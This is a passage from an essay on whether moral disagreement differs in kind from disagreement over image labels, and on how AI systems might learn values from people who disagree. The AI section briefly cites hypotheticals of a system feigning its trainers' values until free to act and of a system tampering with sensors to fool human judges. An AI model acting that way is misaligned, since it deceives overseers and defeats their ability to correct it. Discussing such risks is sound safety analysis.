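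The faces and the proposals produced the same pattern. When threatening faces became rare, students saw threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. When unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it makes them itch.

These results suggest how experience could divide people who share the same values. A reviewer who has just read several shocking proposals might approve the itching plant proposal, while a colleague who has read only harmless ones rejects it. Their disagreement would then have the same cause as a disagreement over a purplish-blue dot. The experiments tracked how people's standards shift over time, but did not measure how much disagreement between people comes from these shifts. Such shifts seem unlikely to explain a lifelong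 dispute about meat.

The experiments also differ in what counts as the correct answer. A dot's colour is a setting on the screen. For the proposals, Levari and colleagues had people online rate whether each study should go ahead and used the average rating as the proposal's "objective ethicality", while acknowledging that the ratings were subjective. They could therefore show that students' standards had moved, but not whether the students had become more or less accurate about ethics. They also kept the proposals that raters differed on least, so the students never saw the most divisive ones.

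Later work raises doubts about whether one mechanism causes all three shifts. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a leading explanation in which people judge an item by where it falls among those they have recently seen, so an ambiguous proposal looks worse after a run of harmless ones. In support, they cite a finding that the shift shrinks or disappears when the rare category includes more extreme examples, which let ambiguous items keep their relative position. But they also cite studies of body size in which people's standards shifted for women but not for men. Recent experience alone should affect both, so what people have learned about a subject probably matters too.

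The shift may also depend on whether people can check their answers. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. With feedback on their answers, volunteers became less willing to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared, and volunteers became at most slightly more willing to report disease. A laboratory can usually confirm what a lesion is, but nobody can give an ethics reviewer that kind of feedback. The first argument for a difference in kind starts from this contrast.

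### Questions that no observation settles

Suppose Sodoma's two people agree on every fact about a farm, including how the animals live, how much pain they feel and how they die, but still disagree about whether killing the animals for food is wrong. Goodwin and Darley write that evidence arguably cannot resolve this sort of disagreement. Moral disagreement therefore seems different from disagreement over image labels, where a sharper photograph would usually show whether a brown smudge is a deer.

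But no observation settles whether a toy gun is a gun, either, so running out of relevant facts is not peculiar to moral disputes.

It is also hard to know when a moral dispute has reached that point. Two people may say they agree about the farm but imagine the animals' experience differently. On this test, the dispute about meat could be more factual than the one about the toy gun, because there is still much to learn about what a pig feels.

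Some philosophers think observation is relevant even to purely moral questions. Werner (2023), in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, explores the view that people can perceive moral properties in the same sense as they perceive tables and tigers. On this view, a visitor to a slaughterhouse might literally see that something wrong is happening. Werner admits that the view is shaky, and it would not settle the dispute about meat by itself. If another visitor saw nothing wrong in the same scene, the two would need some way to find out whose perception was faulty, and there is no obvious way to check this as there is with an image label, where people can look at a sharper photograph.

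### Disagreement in which nobody is mistaken

Another argument for a difference in kind is that both sides of a moral dispute may be free of error. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In one example, Olivia believes that Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity believes that he is not, though both know the paintings well and have thought about the question. Kölbel says faultless disagreements may also concern moral value, but mostly uses examples about taste, where the idea is most intuitive.

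A short proof seems to show that no disagreement can be faultless:

1. Olivia believes that Matisse is better, and Felicity believes that he is not.
2. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
3. If Matisse is not better, Olivia believes something untrue.
4. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

The proof is just as strong if "eating meat is wrong" replaces the claim about Matisse. The responses of realists, relativists and expressivists to it amount to different accounts of what moral disagreement is.

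Realists accept the proof and hold that one side is mistaken about meat, even if nobody can ever find out which. Widespread disagreement alone is not evidence against realism. A hundred people could split evenly over whether ImageNet's desert snake was a viper or a sidewinder, and it would still be a sidewinder. Pölzler and Wright (2019) make a similar point in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, where they say that a rectangular computer screen would still be rectangular if everybody agreed it was round.

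Kölbel objects that this leaves a difference unexplained. People who disagree about how many people are in a room assume that one of them has miscounted, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that either of them has made a mistake. A more moderate realist can reply that "fault" has two meanings. Hu (2020) argues in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* that both people may have followed the norms of good belief even though one of them believes something false. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* likewise argues that moral realists can allow faultless disagreement in this sense.

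Careful people can mislabel an image because they lack a relevant fact. For example, someone might study a photograph of a snake closely and wrongly answer "viper" because they don't know where the photograph came from. Kölbel finds it puzzling that two people could have all the evidence, reason flawlessly, and still reach opposite answers, one of them false. The snake comparison therefore helps the moral realist only if people who disagree about eating meat are also missing something.

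Relativists hold that moral claims depend on standards, which can differ between people or communities. In one version, "eating meat is wrong" means roughly "eating meat is wrong by our standards". Both of Sodoma's people can then be right, but only because they no longer contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not".

Kölbel prefers a version in which both people are talking about the same claim, but its truth depends on the perspective from which someone evaluates it. Their beliefs really conflict, and each is true from its owner's perspective. Kölbel therefore replaces step 4 of the proof with the narrower rule that it is a mistake to believe something that is untrue from one's own perspective. People can still make mistakes under this rule, for example by forgetting what a painting looks like.

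Sodoma objects that this gives people too little reason to reconsider their moral views. If five friends split a restaurant bill and one calculates $43 each while another calculates $45, both should check their arithmetic, but nobody needs to reconsider whether liquorice is tasty because a friend dislikes it. Moral disagreement seems to call for at least some reconsideration, but it is unclear why it would if neither side can be at fault. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* argues more generally that a faultless disagreement never makes it rationally necessary for either side to change its view.

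Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a fact. Kölbel discusses two versions. A. J. Ayer held that people cannot really dispute questions of value, and that when they seem to, they are arguing about related facts. Simon Blackburn accepts that attitudes can be logically related, which makes real moral disagreement possible. Kölbel responds by restating the proof without the word "true". If eating meat is not wrong, then judging it wrong is a mistake, and if it is wrong, then judging it not wrong is a mistake. An expressivist who accepts both statements has to conclude that when two people disagree about eating meat, one of them is mistaken.

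The best reply to the claim that moral disagreement is faultless is that people in a moral dispute still take themselves to contradict each other. Faultlessness fits the labeling dispute better, which reverses the expected contrast. Two annotators who disagree about whether to label a toy gun "gun" can agree that neither was wrong once they explain that only one of them uses the word to cover toys. People who disagree about eating meat are unlikely to find that sort of explanation satisfying. *Disagreements*, by Cohnitz and Marques, describes "faultless" and "merely verbal" as two diagnoses that philosophers have used to argue that a dispute is less substantial than it seems. Both are plausible for the toy gun, and nobody objects to them there, but people who disagree about meat would probably reject both.

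### How ordinary people classify moral claims

Goodwin and Darley tested whether people really do think that somebody must be mistaken. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated 26 statements of four kinds:

- fact, such as that Boston is further north than Los Angeles;
- ethics, such as that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad;
- social convention, such as that wearing pyjamas and a bathrobe to a seminar is wrong behaviour;
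- taste, such as that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton.

The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. For each student, the researchers then picked five statements the student felt strongly about and said that somebody else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that the student might be mistaken. Goodwin and Darley counted a view as fully objective if the student called the statement true or false and said the other person was mistaken.

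By this measure, students treated ethical statements as much more objective than conventions and tastes, and almost as objective as scientific facts. If that result holds generally, ordinary opinion favours moral realism and gives little support to the idea that moral disagreement is faultless.

The answers behind these averages vary widely, however. Pölzler and Wright point out that Goodwin and Darley interpreted as subjectivist almost 30 percent of the answers about disagreement in their study, and almost half of the answers about whether a moral statement can be true or false. Most students treated the statement about bank robbery as objective, but not a statement that research on embryonic stem cells is permissible. Later studies used the same questions but let people decide which statements were moral. Objectivity ratings for the statements that most people considered moral ranged from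 5 to 85 percent.

Answers also depend on the people in the story, the options offered and the respondent's personality. Pölzler and Wright report that people gave more relativist answers when the two sides came from different cultures. When their own research offered several alternatives to objectivism, people chose one of them in 87 to 92 percent of answers. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, found high rates of objectivism about harmful acts after changing the design, for example by varying whether the outsider who disagreed could understand the harmful act. Some apparently relativist answers may therefore mean only "that person doesn't know any better". The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes an experiment in which people more open to new experiences were more likely to say that neither of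 two characters who disagreed had to be wrong.

Pölzler and Wright worry mainly that many of these studies may not measure belief in objective moral truth. Someone who says another person is "surely mistaken" might be expressing confidence or disapproval rather than a theory about truth. *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014) also stresses that judgements vary with the moral claim and with how they are measured. Sarkissian, in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, calls ordinary commitments on this subject "woolier" than most philosophers have assumed.

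Goodwin and Darley's 2012 follow-up makes it harder to use ordinary opinion to decide whether moral disagreement differs in kind or in degree. As Beebe summarizes it, people rated a moral statement as more objective when they thought that more people agreed with it. Pölzler and Wright add that the influence is causal, since experiments that raised the apparent level of agreement made people's answers more objectivist. So when people say that bank robbery is objectively wrong, they may partly be reporting that nearly everyone condemns it. If so, their answers about what kind of claim it is depend partly on how much disagreement they think there is. By the same reasoning, people would probably treat the wrongness of eating meat as less objective than that of bank robbery, simply because they know that people disagree about it more.

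### Concepts with rival uses

Another argument is that some concepts attract disputes by their nature. Gallie (1956) uses the example of a painting in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. People who disagree about whether it was done in oils or in tempera normally agree about what "painted in oils" means, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may also disagree about the proper use of "work of art". Each knows that others use the term differently but still defends one use as the right one.

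Gallie gives the example of an imaginary bowling championship with no points or judges. One team specializes in speed, another in accuracy, and others in height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. Counting supporters would show which team is most popular, but supporters of the other teams would not accept popularity as proof of excellence.

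According to Gallie, a concept is essentially contested if it meets seven conditions:

1. It credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
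6. All sides trace their use back to a shared model, such as an admired team or tradition.
7. Competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or improve the original achievement.

Gallie's real examples are art, democracy, social justice and living a Christian life. One person may think democracy is mainly the power to vote governments out, another equal access to political office, and a third citizens' continuous participation in politics. They may all admire the same popular revolutions and still rank these features differently.

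The disagreement over the toy gun does not fit this pattern. Calling something a gun does not credit it with an achievement, and neither annotator needs to insist that their use of the word is the only proper one. The dispute about meat may fit better if the two sides argue about what it means to treat animals humanely. One side may give most weight to preventing pain and the other to not killing, while both admire the same examples of kindness to animals.

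Gallie considers the objection that the two sides may be using one word for two concepts, in which case they could adopt two words and stop arguing. Gallie answers with conditions 6 and 7, under which the sides share a model and improve by competing to live up to it. But Gallie calls this defence "conditional in the extreme", because competition might instead frustrate the shared aim, or its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. It would be hard to show that disputes over humane treatment have improved it more than using separate words would have.

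The argument's dividing line also differs from the one between moral and non-moral questions. Art meets Gallie's conditions, although judging a painting need not involve morality. Gallie suspects that no purely descriptive concept meets them, but such concepts can still attract persistent disputes. Some astronomers, for instance, still reject the 2006 definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Gallie leaves open whether "moral goodness" and "duty", which are central to ethics, are essentially contested, but notes that people certainly argue over what makes someone a good husband or a good Christian.

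Gallie argues that a dispute can be endless without being irrational, because a good argument may have some force even for people it doesn't convert. For example, someone who favors accurate bowling can recognize that a fast delivery was magnificent and still prefer accuracy. This is another reason, when testing annotators, not to treat their acceptance of opposing reasons as proof that an item is ambiguous.

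### When a definition is not enough

A stipulation ended the dispute about the toy gun, but it is hard to see how one could end the dispute about meat. Suppose both sides agree to use "wrong" for any act that causes avoidable suffering, and agree that eating meat causes it. The meat-eater can accept that eating meat is "wrong" in this sense and still ask, "Should I stop?" Defining "should" as well would only move the dispute to another word, because the two sides disagree about whether to eat animals.

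The best reply is that people also care about the outcome of disputes over ordinary words. Sodoma draws on David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, who use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for an argument about how people ought to use a word. Their examples include what should count as "spicy" when people cook together, "cold" in a shared office, and "rich" when a government decides whom to tax. A more serious example is whether "torture" should include waterboarding. Everyone involved may know exactly what waterboarding is, but the choice of word can affect whether people permit it. The importers who wanted tomatoes to count as fruit also had a practical interest, since the answer decided whether they paid import tax.

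Sodoma uses this idea to defend a form of relativism. When people from different communities disagree about eating meat, each may be urging the other to adopt a particular set of standards for using "morally wrong". An argument about how to use a word can also be an argument about how to live, and the two people can disagree even if each speaks truly by their own community's standards. Sodoma accepts that most people would deny they were arguing about a word, but replies that speakers can be mistaken about how their language works.

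These examples show that practical disputes are not confined to morality, but they also support the original claim. In each case, people continue to disagree after they understand each other's definitions because a decision depends on the word. If everyone in an office agreed to call 18 degrees "cold" but nobody turned up the heating, the people who wanted more warmth would still be dissatisfied. Similarly, if an airline banned guns from its cabins, a passenger whose child had to give up a toy gun would not accept ImageNet's labelling rule as an answer, because the passenger wants to know whether the ban ought to cover toys.

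This argument distinguishes questions about what to call something from questions about what to do. A dispute over a label can involve both, but annotators who sort photographs usually face only the first. A moral verdict can also involve both, but agreeing on the words does not settle what to do. This is the most convincing of the four arguments for a difference in kind. It does not require moral disagreement to be more common than other disagreement, or both sides to be free of error. It also allows that many moral disputes are partly about facts and definitions, which evidence or a rule can settle.

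Two people can argue over whether a Roman general acted wrongly, though neither can affect what the general did. They may still be arguing about which conduct to condemn, and so about standards they would apply today. But if the answer makes no difference to how they act now, it is less clear that they disagree about a practical question.

### What agreement figures can test

Agreement figures bear directly on some parts of these claims and not at all on others.

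| Claim about moral disputes | What labels could show | What they would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No observation settles them | How far agreement rises when everyone learns the same facts | Whether the remaining question has a true answer |
| Neither side is mistaken | Whether each side thinks the other must be mistaken | Whether either side is mistaken |
| People defend rival uses of a concept | Whether each side keeps its own use after learning the other's | Whether one use is better |
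| A definition leaves them standing | Whether people who accept the same definition still disagree about what to do | Whether there is a true answer about what to do |

The claim about definitions is the easiest to test, using both the toy gun and meat examples. Researchers could ask a large group whether a toy gun is a gun and whether eating meat is wrong. They could then define "gun" and "wrong" and ask people to apply the definitions. Agreement should rise on both questions, much as detailed guidelines raised agreement about hate speech. Finally, they could ask whether people would object to a dataset that labels toy guns "gun", and whether people should stop eating meat. If the argument is right, few would object to the dataset, but the group would still disagree about meat.

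The test should also include a practical question about toy guns, such as whether airlines should ban them from cabins. Otherwise, people would have a stake in the meat question but almost no stake in the toy gun question. If people disagreed about the ban as persistently as they do about meat, the result would support a difference between naming things and deciding what to do, rather than between moral questions and all others.

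The hundred dilemmas offer only a little evidence of this sort. People answered the questions about benefit and about what to do without an agreed definition to apply, so the results leave open whether a definition would have closed the gap in agreement.

The rate of moral disagreement cannot show whether realism, relativism or expressivism is correct. If people split 60–40 over whether eating meat is wrong, a realist can say that one side is mistaken, a relativist that the two sides hold different standards, and an expressivist that they have different attitudes. Even if everyone came to agree that eating meat is wrong, the realist could say that people had discovered a moral truth, and the expressivist that their attitudes had converged.

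## Whether AI can learn values from judges who disagree

A team that trains an AI system on people's moral labels has to decide how to handle disagreement among the labelers, whereas a philosopher can leave a moral dispute open. The team also has to ask how closely the system needs to match human values, since people's own values differ.

### Values, faces and missing noses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by almost all human values could still be worthless. A mind with every human value except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might produce the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. Yudkowsky thinks that omitting any one of several values would be ruinous, but not that every omission would be.

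Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these cases remove a whole component of value, and that learning from examples doesn't usually go wrong that way. A person writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose. But image generators had learned to produce convincing faces without being given a full description of one, and Grace found almost no faces with misshapen features. A system might learn values equally well and end up with, for example, a slightly different concept of justice. Grace can't think of a difference that small that would be a disaster.

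The other half of Grace's argument is that people's values probably differ even after long reflection. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI whose values fell within it would be, on average, no worse for any one person than having other people in charge. Grace uses *d* for the distance between the values a system learns and the ones its trainers intended. This distance doesn't have to be zero, only small enough to keep the system's values within the human range, and more data should shrink it. Grace makes an exception for a system that pretends to share its trainers' values until it is free to act, because its *d* could be any size. The system's labels would not reveal the pretence, because it would give the ones its trainers expected.

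Disagreement over ordinary labels partly supports the idea that AI can learn values from judges who disagree. People differ over whether weaving is sewing and whether a notebook is a laptop, yet image and language models are useful, and networks trained on CIFAR-10H's divided votes did slightly better on new pictures. A learner evidently doesn't need concepts that everyone shares exactly. Two readers agree on about two thirds of two-sided moral questions drawn from doubtful cases, so a system that disagreed with a particular reader on a third of them would disagree with that reader no more than another reader does.

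However, a model can be within the human range on every item without having values that any person holds. It might excuse a lie in one story, along with 30 percent of readers, and condemn a nearly identical lie in the next, along with a different 30 percent, though perhaps nobody would give both verdicts. Grace's region is made up of whole sets of values, and votes collected story by story from different people do not show where its edges are. More data also can't remove the differences between the judges.

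### Recognizing a good future

A common objection is that people recognize faces almost perfectly, so they notice a bad one, but they are much worse at recognizing a good future. They could label an awful plan as wonderful, and a system trained on their labels could make the same mistake.

Grace's defenders can reply that image labels are imperfect too, and that training can average out scattered errors, as it did with the careless CIFAR-10N labels. But if everyone calls a kayak a canoe, more labels reinforce the mistake. An expert can correct that label, but nobody is an expert on futures that no one has seen. The objection is therefore weak for the closed door, where readers can judge nearly everything that matters, and strong for plans with large and unfamiliar consequences.

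Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that even a perfect record of what people would say about any two options would not be safe to optimize. An AI could tamper with the sensors that people rely on, so that everything looked fine when it wasn't. Judges who saw only the sensor readings would all approve because none of them would know about the tampering, so high agreement among them would not protect against it.

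### Small errors and powerful search

Jenner and Treutlein accept that some small differences are harmless. Suppose that U is the true value of an outcome and U′ is a system's estimate, which is never off by more than ε. Let *b* be the best outcome and *c* the one the system chooses because it has the highest estimate. Then

U(c) ≥ U′(c) − ε ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The choice is at most 2ε worse than the best outcome. Jenner and Treutlein think Grace's examples of human differences are mostly of this kind, since presumably everyone would object to the tampered sensors if they knew about them.

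They are more worried about estimates that are nearly right in ordinary cases and badly wrong in a few. In an invented example, a system rates a million plans whose true values run from 0 to 100. It is off by at most 1 point on all but one of them, a worthless plan rated at 1,000. The average error is at most about 1 point, and a test on 5,000 random plans would miss the bad one 99.5 percent of the time. But a system that picks the highest-rated plan will always choose the bad one.

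The same problem limits the comparison with faces. A generator that imitates photographs produces normal faces, but an image altered to get the highest possible score from a face detector usually doesn't look like a face. Grace's defenders answer that nobody generates faces that way, because it fails, and that a system need not use its values that way either. A person who wants a good relationship doesn't search for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of having one. Jenner and Treutlein object that imitation is not enough for superhuman performance, because there are no examples of it to imitate. The disagreement is about whether a system can far exceed human ability without searching hard for whatever its learned values rate highest.

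According to the fragility argument, two similar sets of values rank familiar options alike but diverge when an extremely powerful agent searches a much larger set of options. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why this would apply only to machines, since it should hold for people too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about many everyday cases with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might empty it. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky gives as examples of worthless ones, such as repeating the best experience forever.

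Carlsmith expects many people would rule far better than an indifferent machine, and does not conclude that most would be disastrous rulers. Carlsmith concludes instead that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with total power. People with different values live together partly because none of them can impose their values on everyone else. This is limited comfort, since AI may upset that balance of power, which protects only those who have some power.

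Both replies make it harder to infer from label data that an AI system is safe. Forum stories and photo captions describe familiar situations. If people agree with each other or with a model about these situations, that is poor evidence that they would agree about the unfamiliar options a powerful system might find.

### Three targets and a 70/30 split

Even for familiar cases, "learning values from people" can mean predicting the majority label, predicting the whole distribution of labels, or choosing an action on behalf of people who disagree. Suppose 100 people read about someone who learns that a friend's fiancé is seeing someone else. Seventy say to tell the friend, and thirty say to stay out of it.

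A system that always answers "tell" has the majority label right. If each answer is scored against a randomly chosen reader, its accuracy is 70 percent, the ceiling for any single answer. The ceiling does not prevent a perfect prediction of the distribution, because a system can say that 70 percent of readers will answer "tell". Four systems show how the two targets differ:

| Predicted share answering "tell" | Accuracy of its single best guess | Cross-entropy (nats, lower is better) | Distance from the true share |
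| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 99% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 50% (a coin toss) | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.79 | 0.30 |

The system that predicts 99 percent is as accurate as possible when graded on a single answer, but it predicts the distribution worse than an uninformed guess of 50 percent. It is also almost as far from the true share as the system that gets the majority wrong.

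Suppose an AI assistant comes across the fiancé's messages. It can tell the friend, say nothing, or perhaps urge the fiancé to confess. The perfect prediction of a 70/30 split does not determine which it should do. The assistant could follow the majority. It could also tell the friend with a probability of 70 percent, which would match the distribution but treat people in the same position differently by chance alone.

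Strength of feeling might matter too. If seventy people prefer telling with a strength of 1 each, and thirty object with a strength of 3 each, the objections total 90 against 70. But adding these numbers assumes that strengths can be compared between people and that the total should decide, and both are moral claims. It also matters whether the same thirty people lose every such vote, which we can't learn from separate counts for each story. Some people would say the friend's own wishes should decide, whatever the other hundred think.

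Ren and colleagues' most flexible model of individual annotators was the best at predicting each person's moral-content labels for tweets. But when they averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators to get a single label per tweet, it was clearly worse at matching the aggregated labels than a standard model trained on those labels directly. Part of the cause is technical, since the average included predictions for annotators who had never seen similar tweets. This trade-off is not inevitable, because a simpler version that learned only each annotator's general leaning towards particular labels raised average F1 on individual labels from 0.63 to 0.67 and did about as well as the standard model on the aggregated ones.

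### Which errors count

A model's accuracy against majority labels does not show which items it gets wrong. Suppose readers split 98 to 2 on fifty stories and 60 to 40 on another fifty, and two models each depart from the majority on twenty stories. Both models are 80 percent accurate, even if one errs only on the near-unanimous stories and the other only on the closely split ones.

| | Where it departs from the majority | Matches the majority | Matches a random reader |
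| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 20 contested stories | 80% | 75% |
| Model B | 20 clear stories | 80% | 60% |

A model can match a random reader at most 79 percent of the time, so Model A is close to the limit. It sides with a large minority where people disagree, as many readers do. Model B contradicts almost everyone about whether certain acts are wrong, which would worry most people far more.

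Errors on clear items should therefore normally count against a model, while departures from the majority on contested items may not, though this can depend on why the judges disagree. If forty readers overlooked the word "not", a model that gives the same answer as them is also wrong. If the story can be read in two ways, either verdict may be acceptable, although a good adviser would point out the ambiguity. If readers have settled differences of view, one departure means little, but twenty that all favour the same group would show bias. Nearly unanimous judges can also share a false belief, as with the kayak, so a departure on a clear item is worth checking before anyone trains the model to avoid it.

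### How closely current models match people

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models lean the same way as a human majority. Ten people judged each scenario, and their judgments were about how to behave, not moral verdicts as such. When at least 80 but fewer than 90 percent of annotators agreed, the strongest models matched the majority at a rate in the low to mid 80s, in percent. The study concludes that these models regularly depart from clear social norms. But a randomly chosen annotator also matches the majority on these scenarios only 80 to 90 percent of the time. The models therefore depart from the majority about as often as one more person would, though they fall well short as predictors of it. Small models did only slightly better than chance.

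Matching the distribution of human verdicts is harder. For each of their forum dilemmas, Russo and colleagues asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as there were human votes, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. The average difference was 0.25 for OpenAI's models, the best individual models, and 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models. Pooling the answers of all ten models lowered the difference to 0.22. Asking models to answer as forum users of a given age and gender did not help.

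These averages are less impressive than they look. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly from an even split to unanimity, so by a rough calculation, predicting 50–50 every time would give an average difference of about 0.25, as would always giving the majority verdict with complete confidence. The models' errors look more like overconfidence than hedging. They matched people closely when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas they often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". The difference there rose to 0.34 for the OpenAI models and about 0.30 for the pool, whereas two groups of 32 readers from the same evenly divided public would differ by only about 0.10.

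The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Russo and colleagues also asked the models to give their own verdicts rather than predict the vote. A model could be able to predict that readers would be divided and still give the same answer each time, as a person with firm views would.

Larger models come closer to people's average preferences. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model versions on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The human data came from the Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million such decisions. Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, such as age or the number of people, changed a group's chance of being spared, then calculated the distance between a model's nine numbers and the human ones. The distance fell by about 21 percent for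 each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially among smaller models.

Average preferences can hide disagreement, though. If half of all people always spare the younger group and the other half toss a coin, the average is the same as if everyone spared the younger group three times in four. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Takemoto in which larger models leaned the same way as people, but their answers were almost deterministic where human responses were more graded. Russo and colleagues found the same overconfidence on everyday dilemmas.

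*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 forum dilemmas and nearly 30,000 altered versions. Alterations changed a model's verdict most often on dilemmas where its verdict already varied when it judged the same text repeatedly. This inconsistency could help an assistant decide when to present both sides, but only if models are inconsistent on the dilemmas that divide people, and Russo and colleagues' results suggest that they often aren't.

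Models can come closer to the human split in verdicts when somebody supplies data on the range of human reasons. Russo and colleagues recorded which values people mentioned when explaining their verdicts on each topic, drew random sets of values in those proportions, and told the model to reason from a different set each time. They report that this improved alignment by 64.3 percent. Without this data, the models relied mostly on a few values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common.

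A model that gives the same verdicts as people may still do so for different reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked people and five models about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Most of the models ranked the doctor's character much as people did. But every model rated the doctor who reported the fraud as keener to help others than the one who kept quiet, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and people did not. People also suspected the doctor who reported it of more hostility towards colleagues, but the models mostly did not.

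Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found a similar mismatch on 500 items based on the ETHICS dataset. Models often chose the majority label but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. This bears on Jenner and Treutlein's worry about values that are right only in familiar cases. If readers condemn a broken promise because it was a promise, and a model labels it wrong because somebody got hurt, their judgments will match only when the broken promise harms someone.
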